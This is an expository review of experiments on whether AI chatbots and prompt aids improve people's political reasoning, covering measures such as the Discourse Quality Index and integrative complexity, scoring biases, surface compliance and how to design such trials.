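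To detect the bias, researchers have to recalculate the difference between the conditions using another judge's scores. Li and colleagues could do this easily because Gemini has already scored every message. Their reported robustness checks change how group members are weighted and which characteristics are controlled for, but all use Gemma's scores. If the chatbot's advantage shrank substantially under Gemini's scores, that would suggest Gemma had scored the groups it helped too highly. If the advantage stayed the same, the result would be reassuring but not conclusive, because Google makes both models and they may share biases. For this reason, *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) used judges from five different developers.

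Scoring by trained coders who didn't know which condition each message came from would be a stronger check. The existing human sample is too small for this because it has only 36 messages from each condition, which gives a margin of error of almost half a standard deviation for the difference between two conditions. Several hundred messages per condition would be more useful.

A future experiment could also measure favouritism by using two models from different developers. Each would serve as the reflection aid for some of the groups, and both would score every group. If each model gave the groups it had helped a bigger advantage than the other model did, researchers could estimate how much of the improvement came from the choice of judge.

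## Does AI-assisted reflection raise the scores?

AI-assisted reflection can raise the scores, but the evidence is much better for discussion quality than for argument repertoire or integrative complexity. In the trial by Li and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot later had discussions that scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. In a smaller experiment, people gave more reasons, but the increase was not quite significant. No trial seems to have tested whether an AI reflection aid raises integrative complexity.

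The aids also differ in whether people have to find the reasons themselves. Some mostly ask questions, while others show ready-made reasons, often when people are still writing the text that coders will score.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three policies to think about: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, study or do community service.

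People in the chatbot and writing conditions had seven minutes to think about the same questions, which covered their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. Only the chatbot condition gave them responses. Comparing these two conditions is therefore more informative about AI than comparing the chatbot with the video, because that difference also includes the effect of thinking about the policy at all.

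The researchers told the chatbot to reply in two or three sentences, stay neutral and not keep asking for more reasons for the same position. It could ask how a policy would work, step by step. Participants were supposed to supply most of the reasons, but the chatbot could also introduce a competing consideration. In the last two minutes, it turned to summing up the participant's view.

Participants then discussed the policy for ten minutes without AI, in groups of three from the same condition. The chatbot condition had 128 groups, the writing condition 132 and the video condition 131. About a fifth of the 1,465 people recruited did not end up in a complete group, but the losses were similar in all three conditions.

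The table shows the differences in average Discourse Quality Index (DQI) score per message. Cohen's d is each difference measured in standard deviations, and the p-values are adjusted for the three comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and video | 0.23 | 0.31 | .026 |
| Chatbot and writing | 0.19 | 0.27 | .039 |
| Writing and video | 0.03 | 0.05 | .704 |

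About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. A group would have to acknowledge an objection neutrally, instead of ignoring it, in about one extra message in nine to gain 0.23 points. This is a small change, but a chatbot conversation is also cheap.

Writing about the questions alone made almost no difference, so the conversation seems to have added something. But its advantage over writing is less secure than its advantage over the video. When the researchers weighted group members equally, rather than messages, the advantage over the video barely changed (d = 0.29, p = .015), but the advantage over writing fell to d = 0.23 and was no longer significant (p = .054).

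People who used the chatbot were also more likely to look up information outside the study. The chatbot had no access to the web, so when people asked it for facts, it suggested they look them up. Some of the gain may therefore have come from what they read.

### Which parts of the score rose?

The DQI total combines seven scores, and the chatbot groups did not score significantly higher than the video groups on any of them. Respect toward counterarguments contributed 0.08 points of the 0.23-point gain (p = .101), level of justification 0.06 (p = .077) and constructive politics 0.05 (p = .078). The other four dimensions together contributed 0.04. The total can still be significant because small gains in the same direction add up while random variation partly cancels out, but a significant total doesn't show which dimensions the chatbot groups did better on.

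The chatbot groups scored significantly higher than the writing groups on one dimension, level of justification (d = 0.27, p = .035). But seven dimensions and three comparisons make 21 tests, and about one would be significant by chance if there were no real differences. Li and colleagues present these results as exploratory.

The chatbot asked people how their opponents might reason, so one would expect respect toward counterarguments to improve more than any other dimension. The estimated gain over the video has a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.19 points, which is consistent with no effect and with an effect more than twice the estimate. The scores are also uncertain because the judging model and the human raters often disagreed on this dimension.

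The way people divided their points into messages could matter too. Two complete justifications in one message earn a 3, but the same two sent separately earn a 2 each, which gives the person a lower average. The number of messages per person did not differ significantly between conditions. But the main analysis adjusts for starting opinions and demographics, not message length, so longer messages may explain part of the gain.

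### Groups that disagreed

The gain appeared mainly in groups whose members had started on opposite sides. The chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.27 points (d = 0.38) in these 303 groups and 0.03 points (d = 0.04) in the 88 groups without opposing sides. This is plausible, since preparing for objections helps little if nobody objects. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because groups got a 0 for respect toward counterarguments even when nobody had raised any.

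However, there are too few one-sided groups to be confident that the chatbot helped them less. The two effects differ by 0.24 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. One-sided groups also made up 53% of the groups discussing public broadcasting but only 17% of those discussing facial recognition, so the results would look much the same if the chatbot had simply worked badly on public broadcasting.

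The chatbot also did not clearly protect like-minded groups from becoming more extreme. On a scale from 0 to 3, members' opinions moved away from neutral by 0.24 points during the discussion if they had used the chatbot and by 0.36 if they had watched the video. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = .30).

### Knowing a reason and using it

People can score higher on the DQI without knowing more reasons. Li and colleagues illustrate the chatbot's effect with two participants who both strongly opposed live facial recognition because of privacy. In the group discussions, the one who had reflected in writing averaged 3.80 points per message, and the one who had talked to the chatbot averaged 7.40.

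Yet the first participant could state the other side's case. In the written reflection, they said the technology surely "helps find missing persons or criminals on the run". In the excerpts from their discussion, they talked about mistaken identity and police misusing cameras but didn't mention this. Shortly after the chatbot put the public safety argument to the second participant, they told their group that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people, then explained why they still opposed it.

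Both participants had rated their understanding of the other side's reasons at 5 out of 7, and they would probably have scored about the same on a count of the opposing reasons in their reflections. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the average participant. But it shows how a chatbot could improve a discussion by getting people to use reasons that others know but don't mention.

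The DQI also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Of the people who reflected in writing, 42% said explicitly that they didn't know enough about some aspect of the policy, compared with 22% of those who used the chatbot. One likely cause is that the written questions asked everyone what they didn't know, while the chatbot raised this with only some people. People who admitted a gap went on to score slightly lower for level of justification, although their total scores were not significantly lower. Someone who realises they can't explain how a work requirement would operate may well argue for it less forcefully, which could be better thinking even though it earns a lower score.

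Participants' own reports are modest evidence in the chatbot's favor. Before the discussion, chatbot users reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than people in the writing (d = 0.17) or video (d = 0.16) conditions did. Neither difference was significant after the discussion. Total opinion change was also similar across conditions, averaging 0.73 to 0.79 points. The chatbot mainly shifted some of that change to before the discussion.

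This trial comes closer to an unaided test than most because the chatbot was absent from the discussion. But people discussed the same policy soon after the chatbot had helped them sum up their view of it, so the trial can't show whether they would examine a different policy more carefully a week later.

### Prompts beside the comment box

Yeo and colleagues tested aids that people could use while they were writing. In their 2024 experiment, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote a comment about violent video games and youth violence. Three groups could open a panel of prompts that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated:

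- personas, which were invented people with an age, an occupation and a view on the issue
- stories, which presented such perspectives at greater length
- questions about the writer's own life and how it related to the issue

A control group wrote without prompts. The study had 120 participants, 30 in each group, but the researchers removed three outliers and analysed 117. Two human coders scored the comments. The table shows the average scores. Two-sidedness is the proportion of comments that presented more than one viewpoint.

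| Measure | No prompts | Personas | Stories | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument repertoire | 2.72 | 3.60 | 2.86 | 3.40 |
| Number of themes | 2.55 | 3.77 | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Two-sidedness | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Level of justification (0–3) | 2.34 | 2.67 | 2.43 | 2.00 |

The differences in argument repertoire between conditions narrowly missed significance (p = .058), and the result is best read as inconclusive. People who saw personas gave 0.88 more arguments than the control group, about a third more, and an experiment with 30 people per group can easily miss an effect of that size. Yeo and colleagues' conclusion that repertoire was similar in all conditions is therefore too strong. People who already knew more about the topic or tended to reflect more also gave more arguments.

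Other measures did rise significantly. Comments covered more themes when people saw personas or questions. Themes differ from arguments because one argument can touch on several themes. If someone writes that parents who work late can't supervise what their children play, a coder could find one argument but two themes, parenting and work.

The proportion of two-sided comments nearly tripled with personas and more than doubled with stories, both of which present other people's perspectives. The questions asked people to reflect on their own lives and supplied no opposing views. People who saw the questions covered as many themes as those who saw personas, but only 30% of their comments were two-sided. This suggests that personas and stories made comments more two-sided by giving people the other side, or at least reminding them of it.

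The questions group's low score for level of justification may come from the coding rules, which treat support from personal experience as an inferior justification. Ten people in this group mentioned their own experiences, compared with one in the control group. The questions prompted people to do this, so the score may have fallen because the aid worked as intended.

Unlike the original survey measure, this count includes only the arguments people chose to put in one comment. The prompts were available throughout, so even a clear increase would not have shown that anyone could give more reasons without them.

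### The follow-up without a control group

A larger experiment the following year tested which format works best. In *Enhancing Deliberativeness*, Yeo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assigned 200 people to AI-generated personas or stories, presented as text, images, audio or video, with 25 people in each of the eight combinations. Participants could again use the prompts while writing, this time about whether human activity is primarily responsible for climate change.

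People who saw personas as 9-to-12-second videos gave an average of 3.60 arguments, significantly more than those who got personas as text (2.32), images (2.56) or audio (2.60). In a preliminary study, 20 people compared the formats, and those who tried personas liked text best, so people may not prefer the format that draws the most arguments from them. With stories, the format made no significant difference, and the averages ranged from 2.60 to 2.88.

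Every group in the second experiment had prompts, so the experiment compares aids with one another and can't show that any of them is better than none. People who read text personas gave fewer arguments (2.32) than people who had no prompts in the first experiment in 2024 (2.72), but that earlier group isn't a valid control because the topic, the participants and the AI model had all changed.

The choice of topic also makes the two-sidedness score hard to interpret. The evidence on human responsibility for climate change strongly favors one side, so a higher score would not clearly be an improvement. Neither the persona formats nor the story formats differed significantly on this score.

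### More moderate, without better arguments

The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports a change that a measure of argument quality would have missed. In two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants, a chatbot held Socratic dialogues, asking people questions to get them to spell out the arguments for their position.

The first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, compared the Socratic dialogue with reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, and an AI that corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the dialogue than in the other conditions. Grammar correction is a particularly useful comparison because people also get help from an AI, but not with reasoning.

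The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, and compared the dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also gave more money to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the effect extended beyond answers on an opinion scale.

Text analysis of the conversations linked the moderation to greater consideration of other perspectives, but not to better arguments. This is surprising because the chatbot asked people to support their own view. It may also have surprised the researchers, because *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), a trial registration with the same topic and similar conditions, describes the AI dialogue as a way to improve argument quality.

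The explanation is less certain than the moderation itself. The experiment randomly assigned people to a dialogue, but could not assign them to consider other perspectives during it. People already inclined to soften their position may have been more willing to mention the other side, in which case considering it was a sign of the change and not its cause. Still, the result is a good reason to score attention to other views separately from argument quality. Researchers who measured only argument quality could have concluded that the dialogue did nothing.

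In a follow-up a month later, only some of the effects had lasted. There was also little change on issues people had not discussed with the chatbot. If the dialogue had taught people a general habit of considering other views, we might expect it to affect those issues too. The results look more like a change of mind about particular policies.

### More arguments in the group

The clearest increases in the number of arguments come from a bot that adds missing arguments to a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested this bot, ArgumentBot, in two preregistered experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare.

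The researchers first asked 66 experts about the issue and compiled a list of arguments from their answers. Two, five and eight minutes into the discussion, a language model compared the discussion so far with the list and picked one of the missing arguments at random. A bot then posted it as a question, such as "Have you considered reliability?", with a short explanation. The control groups had no bot.

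In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 for groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it, and the control groups averaged 15.4. The bot worked best when it was labelled a moderator. Telling people it was an AI made no significant difference.

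The total number of distinct reasons a group gives doesn't measure any member's argument repertoire. If four residents discuss whether to close the main street to cars and each gives a different reason, the total is four, although each person has given only one. The total is also four if they all give the same four reasons. If a bot then mentions ambulances and one resident takes up the point, the total rises to five, regardless of what the other three have learned.

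Vuk and colleagues also counted the distinct arguments each participant mentioned, which was their main outcome. Across all versions of the bot, the count rose by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, however, the count rose only in the first experiment.

This is closer to an individual measure, but it still doesn't measure repertoire. People got credit for arguments they responded to as well as for those they introduced, so a person who replied to the bot's question about reliability could score a point for an idea the bot had just given them. In both experiments, the average group gained at most two arguments and the bot supplied three, so people taking up the bot's suggestions could account for the whole increase. Like any count of posts, the measure also leaves out arguments that people knew but didn't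 mention.

The bot still served its purpose, which was to get more arguments into the discussion, and participants in both experiments reported encountering more new ones. But they didn't rate the discussion as more open to a wide range of viewpoints. In the second experiment, they also felt they had less opportunity to take part, and in most conditions they rated the discussion as less representative.

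### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Who supplied the reasons | What the researchers scored | When people produced the text | Was the aid present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mostly the participants, though the chatbot could add an opposing consideration | Discussion quality (DQI) | In a discussion after the reflection | No |
| Yeo and colleagues, 2024 | The AI in personas and stories, the participants in answer to questions | Arguments, themes, justification and two-sidedness | While using the prompts | Yes |
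| Yeo and colleagues, 2025 | The AI, in personas and stories | The same features as in 2024 | While using the prompts | Yes |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Mostly the participants, in answer to the chatbot | Argument quality and consideration of other perspectives | During the dialogue | Yes |
| Vuk and colleagues | The participants, plus three arguments from the bot | Distinct arguments per person and per group | During the discussion | Yes |

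Only Li and colleagues scored what people said after the aid was removed. Their result is therefore the best evidence that a reflection aid can improve reasoning beyond the conversation with the AI, at least for a few minutes. Their trial has the strongest design, but its scoring has a serious weakness because the same model served as the aid and the judge. The two experiments by Yeo and colleagues used human coders but left the prompts in place. No trial in the table combines human coding of all the texts with an unaided test.

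The effect sizes in the table are not comparable. Mentioning another view is easier when a persona has just stated one, so a rise from 24% to 70% in two-sided comments is not necessarily more impressive than a rise of a third of a standard deviation in discussion quality.

### What the 2026 trials leave out

No trials from 2026 seem to have measured argument repertoire or integrative complexity after people used an AI reflection aid. Researchers have instead focused on polarisation and opinion change.

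Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views, and those views became significantly less polarised. People can have fewer reasons for a less extreme opinion, or more, so this change doesn't show that the participants took the chatbots' arguments into account, though they may have.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for a discussion with another person by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or presented both sides. People whose chatbot opposed their views changed their opinions more but trusted the chatbot less. People whose chatbot supported their views used more agreeable language in the discussion. This language could earn them points for respect on the DQI, even though their chatbot had never challenged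 them.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to collecting the right material. The researchers asked 527 people in the United States to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or alone in an essay. They measured feelings about political opponents, understanding of other people's perspectives, support for democratic norms and political intolerance.

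The effect of the chatbot depended on which side people had to argue. Among those defending their own view, people who used the chatbot reported understanding the other side better than people who wrote essays (d = 0.74). Among those arguing against their own view, the essay writers reported the better understanding (d = 0.53). One possible explanation is that a chatbot helps by supplying the other side's reasons but hinders people trying to work out those reasons themselves. Only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays, so these comparisons rest on small groups.

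Coders could test that explanation by counting the reasons in the texts that Zhu and colleagues collected, separating those that participants thought of from those the chatbot had already mentioned. They would have to allow for the difference in format, since an essay is a single text and a dialogue consists of replies to someone else's points. Researchers could avoid this problem in a new trial by removing the aid and then asking everyone the same two questions, what their own reasons are and what the other side's reasons are.

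## How easily can scores rise without better thinking?

Removing an aid before the test stops people from copying off the screen, but their scores can still rise for reasons that have little to do with better thinking. They may have worked out what the researchers are looking for, be writing with a reader in mind, or just be writing more. In the extreme case, the whole gain is surface compliance, meaning that the answers have the features being scored without the thinking behind them. This can happen unintentionally. After seven minutes of a chatbot's polite questions, a resident may write "on the other hand" just out of habit.

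### A balanced answer that weighs nothing

Here is another invented answer about whether the town should close its main street to cars.

> Answer H: "This is a complex issue, and there are good points on both sides. On the one hand, closing the street would bring real benefits. On the other hand, it would also have drawbacks, and we must take these seriously. In the end we need to strike the right balance. Overall, I would close it."

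The resident could reuse the answer for a consultation about the swimming pool by changing one word. The table shows how a careless coder, who reacts to the phrases, and a strict coder, who checks what they refer to, might score it.

| Measure | Careless coder | Strict coder |
|---|---|---|
| Argument repertoire (own + opposing reasons) | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 |
| Two-sidedness | Two-sided | Not two-sided |
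| Integrative complexity | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Discourse Quality Index (DQI): level of justification | 1 | 0 |
| DQI: respect toward counterarguments | 3 | Not scored |
| DQI: constructive politics | 2 | 0 |

The careless coder counts "real benefits" as a reason for closing the street and "drawbacks" as a reason against. The strict coder gives no points because the resident never names a specific benefit or drawback.

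A careless coder would give H a 4 for integrative complexity, taking "on the other hand" as a sign of two perspectives and "the right balance" as a hint of a trade-off. A strict coder would find no differentiation, because the University of British Columbia's advice about features that a writer never names is "If it isn't present, don't score it". H may still get a 2, because a practice paragraph full of remarks like "there are exceptions" and "it just depends" gets a 2 for hinting at conditions without stating them. Only a coder who dismissed every sentence of H as a stock phrase would give it a 1. Answer A, which offers two real reasons for closing the street, also gets a 1, so H can score higher than A even when the coder follows the rules.

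Of the three measures, the DQI is the easiest to score well on with phrases alone, at least in a live discussion. On its own, H contains no specific objection for a coder to score. But if the resident says it at a town meeting just after a shopkeeper has spoken, "We must take these seriously" becomes a reply to the shopkeeper, and even a strict coder might have to give it a 2 or a 3 for respect toward counterarguments.

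*Critical Integrative Argumentation*, an article about teaching students to argue, describes three ways to respond to an objection. A student can refute it, which is the usual way, weigh costs against benefits, or offer a "design" argument. Answer C seems to be a design argument, since closing the street only after ten would avoid much of the harm. H does none of these, so it would get no credit for balance under a codebook that required at least one.

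### Asking for what the measure rewards

If the town's form includes the instruction "Please give at least one reason against your view", the resident who wrote answer A will probably mention the shops, which would raise the number of opposing reasons from zero to one. As in Perkins's interviews with high-school students, the resident needs no new information about the issue to do this.

Yeo and colleagues cite an experiment in which even very general questions, such as "what are your opinions on this issue?", improved the quality of the opinions people gave.

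More detailed instructions can change the structure of what people write. *Do Goals Affect the Structure of Students' Argumentative Writing Strategies?* compared students who had a general goal for an essay with students who had a more elaborate one. Those with the elaborate goal wrote more persuasive essays that responded to other standpoints. The structure of the students' arguments accounted for this effect, so the goal seems to have worked by getting them to make certain argumentative moves. But a researcher couldn't tell from the essays whether these moves had helped the students decide what they thought.

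Instructions may also work better on some people than on others. Alisat (1992), in *Authoritarianism and integrative complexity*, asked students to propose solutions to social conflicts, then used "prodding" questions to encourage more complex reasoning. Students who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a set of attitudes that includes deference to authority, gave simpler first answers than low scorers on all the conflicts, including those unrelated to authoritarian issues. But they were somewhat more likely to respond to the prodding with more complex reasoning.

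Alisat suggests that the two groups may be equally capable of complex solutions but differ in what they produce first. That interpretation is reasonable, but people who defer to authority may also be especially willing to give a researcher what the researcher seems to want. If so, the result is as much evidence of compliance as of hidden ability.

Instructions also change what a score means. Once everyone has been asked for an opposing reason, giving one mainly shows that a person read the instructions. How they use the reason is then more informative than whether they mention it.

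### Writing for an audience

People also reason differently on paper when they expect to defend their views. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, gave 325 people five minutes to write down their thoughts on each of four issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some expected no further discussion. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. This second group either knew nothing about that person's views or believed the person was consistently liberal or conservative. The researchers also varied whether people listed their thoughts before or after rating their opinions. The table shows the average integrative complexity of the thoughts.

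| Expected audience | Thoughts listed before giving an opinion | Thoughts listed after giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to talk to someone with unknown views raised integrative complexity by about half a point if people had not yet committed to a position, and lowered it by a quarter of a point if they had. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people who have not yet taken a stand try to anticipate objections from any direction, while those who have taken one look for reasons why they were right.

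A count of reasons would not have shown the increase. Among people who listed their thoughts before rating their opinions, those who expected no audience gave an average of 1.75 liberal and 0.78 conservative thoughts per issue. Those who expected their audience to be a person with unknown views gave 1.64 and 0.89, the same total of 2.53. They evidently related their thoughts to each other differently without having more of them. Conversely, people who expected no audience gave more thoughts after rating their opinions (2.97) than before, but their complexity hardly changed.

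It matters whether the audience changed what people thought or only what they were willing to write. The researchers had promised that the thought lists were confidential and untraceable and that another institution would analyse them. The discussion partner would see only the opinion ratings. People therefore had little reason to show off in their lists, and Tetlock and colleagues interpret the increase as real self-criticism. They are probably right, although some participants may have used the lists to rehearse what they planned to say.

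Audiences can change opinions as well. Among people who listed their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience gave more liberal ratings (5.49 on a seven-point scale) than those expecting no audience (4.80), and those expecting a conservative audience gave more conservative ones (4.37). When the researchers took account of the thoughts people had listed, these shifts became smaller but didn't disappear. So people's thinking seems to explain only part of their shift towards the audience's view.

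Evidence from politics is mixed on whether leaders choose how complex to sound. If they do, their public statements should become simpler before a war while their private papers stay the same. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock report that two studies found this sort of difference between public and private documents and three did not. They also point out that leaders planning a surprise attack have a good reason to sound open-minded, yet their statements become simpler. This makes it doubtful that people can always show the level of complexity that would serve them best. A grim, simple statement could itself be the strategy, and leaders could be writing even their diaries for posterity, but with these additions the strategic explanation would fit any result and so be of little use.

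A chatbot may act as an audience. If it stays neutral, people don't know what it will object to next, which resembles the condition that raised complexity most. Some of the benefit of talking to a chatbot could therefore come from having to answer anyone at all, though people may not feel accountable to a machine in the way they do to another person.

The order of the questions could matter too. An aid that asks people to announce a position and then defend it may make them less willing to reconsider it. Asking for a private rating first seems less harmful, since in the experiment, people who gave their opinions first but expected no audience wrote no more simply than those who listed their thoughts first.

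### Writing more

People tend to rate longer answers more highly. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament, people rated the quality of forecasters' explanations for their predictions. Karvetski and colleagues found that the square root of an explanation's word count correlated at .62 with its average rating. Length alone can therefore account for about 38% of the variation in the ratings, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of individual forecasts. Because the correlation is with the square root, extra words matter less as a text gets longer. Going from 25 words to 100 adds as much to the expected rating as going from 100 to 225.

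This correlation doesn't prove that the raters rewarded length itself. Longer explanations may have contained more evidence, and the raters may have rewarded that instead. Length mattered much less to integrative complexity in Tetlock's parliamentary interviews, but those passages were all roughly a paragraph long, so differences in length were too small to reveal much of an effect.

Reason counts are linked to length in a more basic way, because giving five reasons takes more words than giving one. An aid that gets people to write more gives them more chances to score. A coder who applies the repetition rule carefully can at least ignore padding. If the resident who wrote answer A added that "the danger cars pose is a serious one, and nobody should underestimate it", the answer would be longer but still contain two reasons.

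The separate text boxes that Menon and colleagues tested increased both the length of replies and the number of reasons in them. Yeo and colleagues put the increases at up to 35% for length and 25% for reasons. If both figures describe the same replies, people gave about 7% fewer reasons per word.

### Borrowing from the AI

An AI can raise a person's reason count by supplying reasons. Suppose a resident who can think only of danger and noise asks a chatbot about the main street, and the chatbot mentions delivery vans, disabled access and ambulances. If the resident repeats all three, the count rises from two to five. A coder who sees only the answer can't tell whether the resident understands the new reasons or is just repeating them.

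Structure seems harder to pick up this way. Houck (2013), in *Cueing Complex Thought*, had people read a paragraph and then write their opinion on the same topic or an unrelated one. The paragraphs varied in integrative complexity, but people who read complex ones did not write more complexly on either topic. This counts against the idea that users simply imitate how a chatbot organises an argument. They could still borrow its reasons, since a person can add a reason to a list without making the answer more complex. Reading one paragraph is also a much weaker influence than a conversation with a chatbot that responds to what the person has just said.

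Houck also found that people were more likely to agree with complex opinions and thought them more persuasive than simple ones. A chatbot that presents its points in a complex way might therefore persuade people more easily, even if their own thinking doesn't become more complex.

Researchers who score historical documents have a similar problem with ghostwriters. According to Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, studies comparing leaders' personal letters with their public statements from the same period found no significant differences in complexity. Many of the documents also had extensive changes in the leader's own handwriting. These findings are less reassuring about AI than about speechwriters, because a speechwriter usually tries to sound like one politician, whereas a single chatbot may help thousands of people and push all their answers towards the same style.

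There is some evidence from scientific writing that style can make the same results sound bolder. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025) tries to separate the effect of style from that of results. A language model received the methods and results of machine learning papers and wrote new abstracts in the styles of thirty different characters. Another model then compared pairs of abstracts and chose the one that made stronger claims. It chose the most cautious character's abstracts over the originals in 14% of comparisons, and the most assertive character's in 94%.

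Qiu and colleagues used these comparisons to score 8,485 real abstracts from 2017 to 2025. Rhetorical strength rose sharply after 2023, and in 2024 and 2025, papers with stronger rhetoric also showed more signs of AI use. They conclude that AI writing assistance caused most of the increase. The link with AI use is a correlation, and bold claims are not the same as good reasoning. But the comparison between characters shows that the same material can come across differently when only the writing changes.

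### Hidden ability and adopted reasons

A prompted answer can still reflect real thought. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock cite Ceci and Ruiz's argument that dull tasks lead researchers to underestimate how complexly people can think. Someone who writes answer A on a council form might write something as complex as answer C about their own child's school. If a prompt leads that person to make an effort, the higher score may measure their ability better than the lower one did.

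The town may not care whether anyone's ability has changed. If one extra line on a form gets residents to think about disabled access before they vote, the town has what it wanted at very little cost. If instructions alone had a large effect, there would be less reason to buy a chatbot, but that wouldn't show that the residents had only pretended to think.

One way to check whether higher scores reflect better thinking is to look for changes in something the prompt didn't ask for. In *A conditional threat-regulation model*, people wrote about an ongoing threat or about something else, in either a deliberative or an intuitive condition. Their writing was more integratively complex in the deliberative condition (b = 0.24). People who wrote more complexly also endorsed fewer stereotypes about Asian people (b = −0.37) and Black people (b = −0.21), which would be odd if the complexity were only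 empty phrasing. However, the researchers could not randomly assign people to a level of complexity, and people who stereotype less may have written more complexly for other reasons. In the earlier experiments on accountability, Tetlock and colleagues report that people who expected to justify their views paid more attention to later evidence and revised their first impressions more readily, which one wouldn't expect if accountability had affected only their prose. But accountability also made people pay more attention to irrelevant information.

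There is also a good case for counting borrowed reasons, since people get most of their reasons from someone else. A resident who read about ambulance access in the local paper earns the same point as one who worked it out alone. If the resident understands the reason and accepts it, it is hard to see why a chatbot should be a worse source than a newspaper.

Researchers can test whether residents understand the reasons they give. For example, they could ask whether closing the street would still be a problem for ambulances if the town blocked it with posts that emergency crews can lower. A resident who understands the reason will see that the problem mostly disappears, while one who remembers only that ambulances count against closure may repeat the point. Researchers could also ask how much the reason matters to the resident's own view, because a person may understand a reason but mention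 it only because the chatbot did.

### What instructions alone would have achieved

A randomized trial with the right comparison groups can show how much an AI adds to simpler influences. Suppose researchers randomly assign residents to three groups. Everyone lists reasons for and against closing the main street, and each group's average score is 3.0. The first group then answers again. The second answers again after reading instructions to consider both sides. The third answers again after an AI gives them the same instructions and discusses the issue with them.

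| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retest | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Instructions alone | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| AI | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The AI group gained 2.0 reasons, but the AI contributed 5.0 − 4.4, or 0.6, which is less than a third of the gain. People gained 0.4 just by answering a second time, perhaps because they had been thinking about the street in the meantime, and instructions added another 1.0. If the researchers had tested only the AI group, they might have attributed all 2.0 to the AI.

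Detecting such a small contribution requires a large trial. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 2, researchers need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6, but only about 25 per group to detect the difference of 1.6 between the AI and simple retest groups. A team with a small budget will be tempted to leave out the instructions group, but they need that group to isolate the AI's effect.

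The groups also need to match in other ways, such as how much time they have. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the writing and chatbot groups had the same number of minutes. Researchers could also add a group who write for a human reader who never replies, to find out how much of the remaining 0.6 comes from having an audience.

### Checking the coders and the text

The coders shouldn't know which group an answer came from. Tetlock and colleagues had two people score the thought lists, one of whom knew neither the hypotheses nor the conditions. Their scores correlated at .87, and where they disagreed, the researchers used the blind coder's score. It would have been safer for both coders to work blind, because two coders can agree on a score even when one of them reached it with the hypothesis in mind.

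Blinding doesn't help if the coders are fooled by answers like H. Researchers could plant a few such answers among the real ones and see what scores they get. They could also adapt the method of Qiu and colleagues by rewriting a real answer in several styles without changing its reasons. If a fluent version of answer A scored a 3 for integrative complexity and the original scored a 1, polish might account for part of any rise in scores from using an AI. This test would work equally well on human coders and language models.

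If an aid helps people think of more reasons, they will need more words to state them, so a statistical adjustment for length will remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Without the adjustment, an aid that only makes people wordier will seem to improve their reasoning. Researchers can report the result with and without the adjustment. They can also limit the problem in advance by giving everyone the same word limit, much as Qiu and colleagues kept each rewritten abstract within fifteen words of the original's length.

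Coders can check for borrowed reasons by comparing each answer with the person's conversation with the AI and marking the reasons that the AI mentioned first. A match doesn't prove borrowing, because a chatbot will often mention common reasons that the person would have thought of anyway. No trial of a reflection aid seems to have made this comparison systematically.

Researchers can estimate the number of coincidences by having the AI choose its reasons at random from a fixed list. Suppose the AI in the invented trial gives each resident three reasons. On average, 40% of the residents given a particular reason use it in their answers, compared with 10% of those not given it. The AI then accounts for 0.3 uses of each reason it gives a resident, or 0.9 per resident. But the AI group averaged only 0.6 more reasons than the instructions group, so its residents must have given about 0.3 fewer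 reasons of their own.

### Waiting, and changing the subject

A delayed unaided test can show what people have kept. The researchers could test all the groups again two weeks later, without the AI or the instructions, on the main street and an issue nobody has discussed, such as whether the library should fine late borrowers. The table shows how people who had used the AI should compare with those who only took the retest.

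| What happened to people | Main street, straight after | Main street, two weeks later | New issue, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| They followed the AI's cues or repeated its words | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| They learned reasons about the main street | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| They began to look for both sides by habit | Higher | Higher | Higher |

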